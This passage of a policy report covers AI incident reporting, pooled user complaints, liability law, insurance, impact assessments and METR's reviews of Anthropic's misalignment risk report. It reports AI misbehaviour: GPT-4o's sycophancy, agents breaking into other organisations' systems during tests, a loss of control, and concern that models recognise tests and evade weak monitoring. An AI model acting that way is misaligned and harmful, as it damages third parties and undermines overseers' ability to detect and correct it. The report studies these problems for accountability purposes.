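Developers' incentives are harder to fix than the workload. If reporting an incident can lead to a lawsuit, a company has a reason to monitor less so that it finds fewer incidents. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For the EU, it also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does, or at least treating them as acting in good faith.

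Protection from fines for reported incidents seems reasonable for near misses, which have no victims. It is harder to justify after harm, especially if it also stopped injured people from suing. A regulator could instead lower the fine for prompt reporting, without limiting victims' right to sue.

The rules may soon change, because California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one in July.

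### Pooling users' reports

Regulators and companies can also learn from the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. In the GPT-4o case, so many users posted similar complaints online that OpenAI noticed. Dai and colleagues point out that this worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few hundred benefit applicants would probably never get that much attention online.

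In a proposal first published in 2025, Dai and colleagues describe a scheme in which people report problems with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to a response that the administrator has planned in advance. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect separate news stories about many systems.

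The model for incident reporting is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. One case of heart inflammation after vaccination proves little, since people also develop it without a vaccine. But if officials receive more reports of it after one vaccine than the usual rate would predict, they investigate. Such reports drew attention to heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

In the city, 1,200 applicants a year are wrongly flagged, and 720 of them have irregular earnings. If one in ten of those wrongly flagged reported a late payment, the city would receive 120 reports. Of these, 72, or 60%, would come from people with irregular earnings, who are only 20% of applicants. Sorting the reports by type of earnings would reveal this pattern, which an official answering one complaint at a time would miss.

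If people with irregular earnings were half as likely to complain, they would send 36 of 84 reports, or 43%, and the pattern would still be visible. But the city could not work out the true rate of wrong flags from the reports alone, because it would not know how many people had stayed silent. An organised campaign could also produce a false pattern. The reports are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for proving that a system is at fault.

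Dai and colleagues also describe a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and researchers could have spotted this almost as it happened. A year later, OpenAI said such deeply personal use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A company that had been counting these posts might have tested for sycophancy sooner.

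In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed how people who find a flaw in an AI system could disclose it, and Gailmard and colleagues drew lessons from reporting systems in public health and transport.

### Who has to pay

Incident reports may prevent further harm, but they do not compensate the people already hurt. The main recent change to compensation rules in the EU is the revised Product Liability Directive. As adopted in 2024, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective program does not have to prove that its maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

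The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss on their own, so the city's applicants could not use it to recover their late fees. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or the liability of public bodies.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 but the EU never adopted, would have dealt with some of these other claims. According to Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, it would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and the damage. They considered it too weak because victims would still have had to prove the fault, and they favoured strict liability, which does not require this. They also objected to making victims' rights depend on the AI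 Act's risk classes, since a court deals with a harm that has already happened.

American victims mostly rely on older laws not written for AI. One family's lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that OpenAI made changes after the suit and that Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was "encouraged" by them. A lawsuit can lead a company to act before any court has ruled. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults from its chatbots (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

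On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state argues that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the way it develops models is a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

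The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled users as a million violations by each, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It has asked for a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices as well, and that order might improve safety more than the penalties would.

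Prosecutors could also try using the federal law against computer hacking. LawAI thinks there is an argument for applying it to such incidents, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no person told the agents to break in. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to companies that recklessly let their agents break in.

Liability is even harder to settle when harm crosses borders. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts and laws would apply.

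One alternative is a compensation fund, like those for people injured by vaccines. Victims could get money without proving which company in a long chain was at fault. Tran asks, however, why taxpayers should cover the risks of private products that don't clearly benefit the public as vaccines do. AI developers could pay into the fund themselves, but charging careful and careless companies the same amount would give neither a reason to improve.

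### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it can also make the insured company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

In the earlier worked example, a company with assets of $30 million skipped $2 million of safeguards that would have cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose the law now requires the company to insure against the whole $100 million, and the insurer charges only the expected cost of the harm. If the insurer can check whether the safeguards are in place, it will charge $5 million without them and $1 million with them. Spending $2 million on safeguards then saves the company $4 million in premiums, so it adopts them.

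If the insurer can't check whether a company takes care, it has to charge the same price either way. The small company then gains nothing by taking care, so it still doesn't. A rich company that took care because it would have had to pay for the harm may stop once it is insured, which would raise the expected harm from $1 million to $5 million.

The insurer can limit this by making the rich company pay part of any loss. If the company had to pay the first $60 million, taking care would save it $2.4 million, so it would again choose to spend the $2 million. Insurers can also inspect companies, refuse to cover careless ones and fund safety research. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

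Trout finds that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't a company's customers. As Weil argued, these people can't pressure a developer by switching to a competitor. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

Insurers are starting with the risks that are easier to insure. Tran notes that some are testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements, but policies usually exclude catastrophes. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by only one developer would not meet that developer's requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

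One insurer for the whole industry could see every developer's failures and would not have to cut prices to compete. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might prefer lenient inspections if they all wanted to release models quickly. It would also have little past data for setting prices. Incident reports would help, especially reports of near misses, because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with other parts of government but does not provide for sharing them with insurers.

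## Whether impact assessments find and reduce harm

Suppose the city had completed an impact assessment before it installed the letter-reading update. When the charity phoned six weeks later, people would reasonably ask whether the city had really done the assessment, whether it was thorough, whether the city changed anything because of it, and whether fewer people came to harm as a result.

Most of the evidence on impact assessments is about whether they were completed. A government can easily count completed forms, but someone may have filled them in carelessly, and officials may ignore even a careful assessment. It is hardest to find out whether an assessment reduced harm, because somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it.

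Suppose the city's wrong flags fell from 1,200 to 900 in the year after an assessment. If applications had also fallen, from 20,000 to 15,000, the rate of wrong flags would have stayed at 6%. If applications had stayed at 20,000, the rate would have dropped to 4.5%, but the cause might have been an improvement the software company sent to every customer. If the rate fell just as much in a neighbouring city that used the tool without assessing it, the assessment probably made no difference.

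A company might judge face recognition software by the difference in its accuracy between young Black women and older white men. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that this difference is only an indirect measure of harm, because it leaves out the distress and lost money of people the software keeps failing to recognise. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between benchmarks, which measure a system's immediate output, and programme evaluation, which can measure what happens once people use it. An assessor who relies on benchmarks can therefore misjudge the software's effects even when the measurements are accurate.

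### Whether organisations do the assessments

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law on hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify job applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the software selected 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish this figure and keep using the software, although discrimination law might still forbid it.

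For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without a posted audit may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to need one. Some may have used no such software and others may have interpreted the law narrowly, but nobody outside the companies could tell which explanation applied.

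New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's hotline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because job applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

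Canada's federal scheme also started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that runs the scheme. Departments have since published more, but according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department. That department may use more automation than others, or it may be more diligent about publishing.

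In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI systems. Das and Ahmed (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and argue that the design of such registers affects what outsiders can hold the government to account for. Someone could compare the register with the published assessments to find systems without one, but those systems might not need one, since the rules cover only systems that help make decisions about clients. The comparison would be much more useful if each entry stated whether the department had to do an assessment and, if not, why.

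### What a completed form can leave out

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The program can automatically find routine applicants eligible, but an officer still screens them, and only officers can refuse an application. Officers don't see the program's analysis.

The department completed Canada's standard questionnaire, in which only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The score placed the system at Level II, or moderate impact, and the department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It described bias tests, records of changes and ways for officers to override the system, but repeatedly said that the supporting documents were not public.

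Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council called the method "excellent, simple and clear". The program is a decision tree, a series of rules that staff can read. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these documents with what applicants wrote online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to sort them by topic. Three of the 42 topics were specific to temporary visas, and the researchers closely read the posts on those topics, roughly 160 or about 5% of the total.

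The applicants knew nothing about decision trees. They tried to work out how much money they needed in the bank, whether an American visa would speed up their applications, and how long they would have to wait. One reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents to come before the birth in November, but the department had already refused them a visa once, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

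These posts show a weakness in the assessment, because the department treated refusals as reversible, but a visa granted in December does not help someone who needed her parents in November. Das and colleagues also found that the department had described testing for gender bias but paid little attention to nationality, which worried applicants a great deal.

The posts can't show that the program caused any of these problems. Officers made the refusals, and waits may have grown because more people applied. People whose visas arrive promptly also have less reason to post about them, and Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative. The study is evidence about how thorough the assessment was but can't show whether the program increased or reduced harm.

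To find that out, the department could compare waiting times before and after it introduced the program, separately for simple and complex cases. Suppose everyone used to wait 200 days. If the 70% of applicants with simple cases now waited 100 days and the rest waited 300, the average wait would fall to 160 days even though people with complex cases were waiting longer. Das and colleagues argue that this kind of sorting mostly benefits people whose cases were already easy.

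The quality of an assessment also depends on who fills in the form. IT departments often completed Canada's early assessments, and officials interviewed by World Privacy Forum said that quality improves when lawyers and subject experts take part. This is plausible, but the officials were judging their own scheme. World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that people can misread the scores, especially if the form comes with little guidance.

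### What happened when students used the forms

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three impact assessment forms on 38 university students in an 80-minute online class. The forms came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and a council of American federal technology officials. Teams of three or four imagined they worked for a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams assessed the chatbot as a general-purpose product, and the others as a tool for interviewing job candidates.

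Each student answered a questionnaire before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. On a scale from 1 to 5, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, while average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. After the exercise, some students listed harms that nobody had mentioned before it, such as job losses, and more students suggested what to do about the problems.

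The students noticed the harms their form prompted them to consider. All five who listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards had used the Microsoft form, which specifically mentions it. Several users of the American government form worried about children, and only that form had a question about them. A busy assessor will probably leave out any type of harm that the form doesn't mention.

Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance and present the study as preliminary. It had no comparison group that discussed the chatbot for equally long without a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the effect. The study suggests that these forms influence what people think about. Because the product was imaginary, nobody could learn whether a company would have changed it.

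Some of the students' criticisms apply to real assessments. One student wanted to see which alternative answers would lower the Canadian score. This could help an honest team improve its system, but a dishonest team could use it to lower the score just by changing its answers. Another pointed out that many mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, so a company could satisfy them with any in-house procedure. Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot struggled with questions about its final use, and a developer might have the same difficulty with a frontier model.

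### When a trial teaches more than a form

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair program for choosing which welfare applications officials should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The program, Smart Check, considered 15 characteristics and left out gender and nationality. The city tested it for bias and consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

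Tests of an early version of Amsterdam's program found that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the program on new applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often. It also did no better than the city's own staff, and the city abandoned it.

An assessment form could not have shown Amsterdam which group its corrected program would treat worse. It could have warned the city about bias in general, but the city already took that risk seriously. The training data covered people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, who may differ from ordinary applicants. The pilot led the city to drop the program before general use. Most published assessments report no such result.

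A trial can also show that a controversial tool helps. In the United States, child protection workers have to decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a randomly chosen set of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Developers had trained the scoring program on roughly 500,000 past cases and excluded race. Workers did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

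Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records for the whole state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams could not. The teams with the score did not investigate more families overall. They seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate, partly because the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to discuss what had changed.

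Critics fear that such programs will repeat past discrimination. In Grimon and Mills's study, workers who had the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often than workers who did not, and Grimon and Mills could not detect an increase in harm to those children. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups were about half as large when workers had the score, but these reductions were not statistically significant, and Black children made up less than 4% of the sample.

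The trial is much stronger evidence about harm than a questionnaire, but it has limits. Hospital visits are an imperfect sign of abuse. The main result combined six types of visit. The researchers had chosen these types in advance, but not how to combine them, and the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The county was wealthier than average and mostly white, and its workers decided in groups. The result might be different in a county where one overworked person makes each decision.

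The trial also tested a tool rather than an impact assessment. A government could test assessments in the same way by requiring them from a random half of its departments and comparing the harm done by the two groups' systems. None of the studies by Das and colleagues, Johnson and Heidari, or Grimon and Mills made this kind of comparison, so they can't show how much harm assessments prevent.

The city could apply the Colorado design to its own tool by hiding the flags from officials for a random half of applications and comparing late and improper payments between the two halves. This would be a reasonable way to study benefit payments, provided the city compensated anyone wrongly made to wait, but a terrible way to find out whether a frontier model helps people make biological weapons.

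### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Frontier developers can't run such trials for catastrophes, so outsiders have to judge the developers' arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities might jump suddenly as they grow. It also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but is hardly independent.

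In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training.

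They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters as much as the agreement. If Anthropic's safeguards had kept the risk low, they might also work on a somewhat stronger model. But if the models were safe mainly because they lacked ability, that reason for confidence will no longer hold as they improve.

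Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Still, if a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the reviews that the developer accepts.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is valuable before anything has gone wrong, because a company is supposed to be more careful after crossing such a threshold.

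Better access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, a legitimate concern when the evidence is about how to speed up AI research. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing but must trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR notes that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

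These reviews have had some effect on what Anthropic writes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version, though changing a report does not change a model or its safeguards.

Preparing evidence for METR led Anthropic to find a failure it had missed. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The tests included a fourth incident, from January.

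Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. Expecting to show its records to an outsider was enough to make Anthropic look in places it had missed, so METR did not have to discover the incident itself.

### Paperwork or leverage?

A sceptic can make a strong case that impact assessments are mostly paperwork. The organisation that wants to use a system usually writes the assessment, chooses the evidence and decides what to publish. In New York, employers also decide whether they need an audit. If the city's benefits department had promised to save money with the tool, its staff would have little reason to look for a group with an 18% error rate.

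Defenders can reply that even a biased assessment is useful to outsiders. Kaye (2025), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Canada's published assessments are an immigration lawyer's main public source of information about the government's systems. Das and colleagues could criticise the visa program's assessment only because the department had published it. A false statement in an assessment can also become evidence in court, whereas without a written record it is hard to prove that an official ignored a danger.

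Assessments can also slow a project down. In Canada, experts review systems at Level II and above before production, so they can object while the department can still change the design. Delay can give opponents leverage, as American environmental law shows. A 1969 law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency may still choose a harmful project once it has studied the harm properly. But opponents can sue over a poor study, and an agency may prefer to improve the project to avoid years in court.

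Delaying a good system also harms people. If the Colorado result holds elsewhere, a county that spent an extra year on forms before adopting the score would have failed to prevent some injuries to children. A short trial of the score would have been a better use of that year.

The defenders' reply holds only if somebody can use the record. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) describes ten components of an assessment process. The last, harms and redress, is often missing. A lawyer can use a published assessment to challenge a visa decision, but a job applicant who never learns that software rejected them can't do much with an audit on an employer's website. Publication can also make assessments worse, because a company that fears lawsuits may describe its risks as vaguely as possible. Giving a regulator the full assessment and publishing a shorter version would reduce this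 problem only if the regulator read the full one.

Assessments are therefore worth requiring where an outsider can check the answers and demand changes. Without such an outsider, an organisation that already cares about harm may still learn something from the assessment, but a careless one can complete it and change nothing.

### How to judge an assessment

Canadian peer reviewers have a short checklist that works well elsewhere too. Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* asks them to consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether correcting any mistakes would change the system's impact level. Readers who can't see the supporting documents can still look for specific entries that somebody could later prove wrong. Here is how the city's assessment might look with weak and strong entries:

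| What to look for | Weak entry | Stronger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each group | The tool wrongly flags 6% of applicants | It wrongly flags 18% of the 4,000 applicants with irregular earnings and 3% of the other 16,000 |
| Evidence from real use | The supplier has tested the tool | For three months, we hid the flags for a random half of applications and compared late payments |
| A change to the system | We take applicants' concerns seriously | On 3 March we began paying applicants while we check them |
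| A reason to stop | We will monitor performance | We will switch the tool off if any group's rate is above 8% for a month |
| Outside review | Senior staff approved this assessment | The ombudsman saw all the test results and published two objections |
| Gaps in knowledge | No significant risks remain | We do not know how many delayed applicants miss a rent payment |

The dated change is the most informative entry, because an outsider can ask applicants whether the payments arrived. A promise to stop above 8% is also useful, but only if the city publishes the monthly rates and somebody outside the department can insist that the system be switched off. If the assessment led to no changes, the design may already have been good, but the assessors should be able to say which alternatives they rejected and why.

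The date of the latest update is another clue. Canadian departments must review and update their published assessments on a schedule, and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Even a good assessment of the city's tool would not cover clumsy English if it was done before the tool could read letters.

For a frontier model, readers should also look for the main reason the developer thinks the risk is low, and what would make that reason stop being true. They should check whether an outside reviewer accepted the reason as well as the conclusion, how much the reviewer saw, and whether the developer could block publication.

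A frank assessment often looks worse than a vague one. If one supplier reports that its tool wrongly flags 18% of people with irregular earnings and another reports only an overall rate of 6%, a hurried official may choose the second, although the two tools could be equally bad. The official should ask the second supplier for its figures by group before treating its tool as safer.
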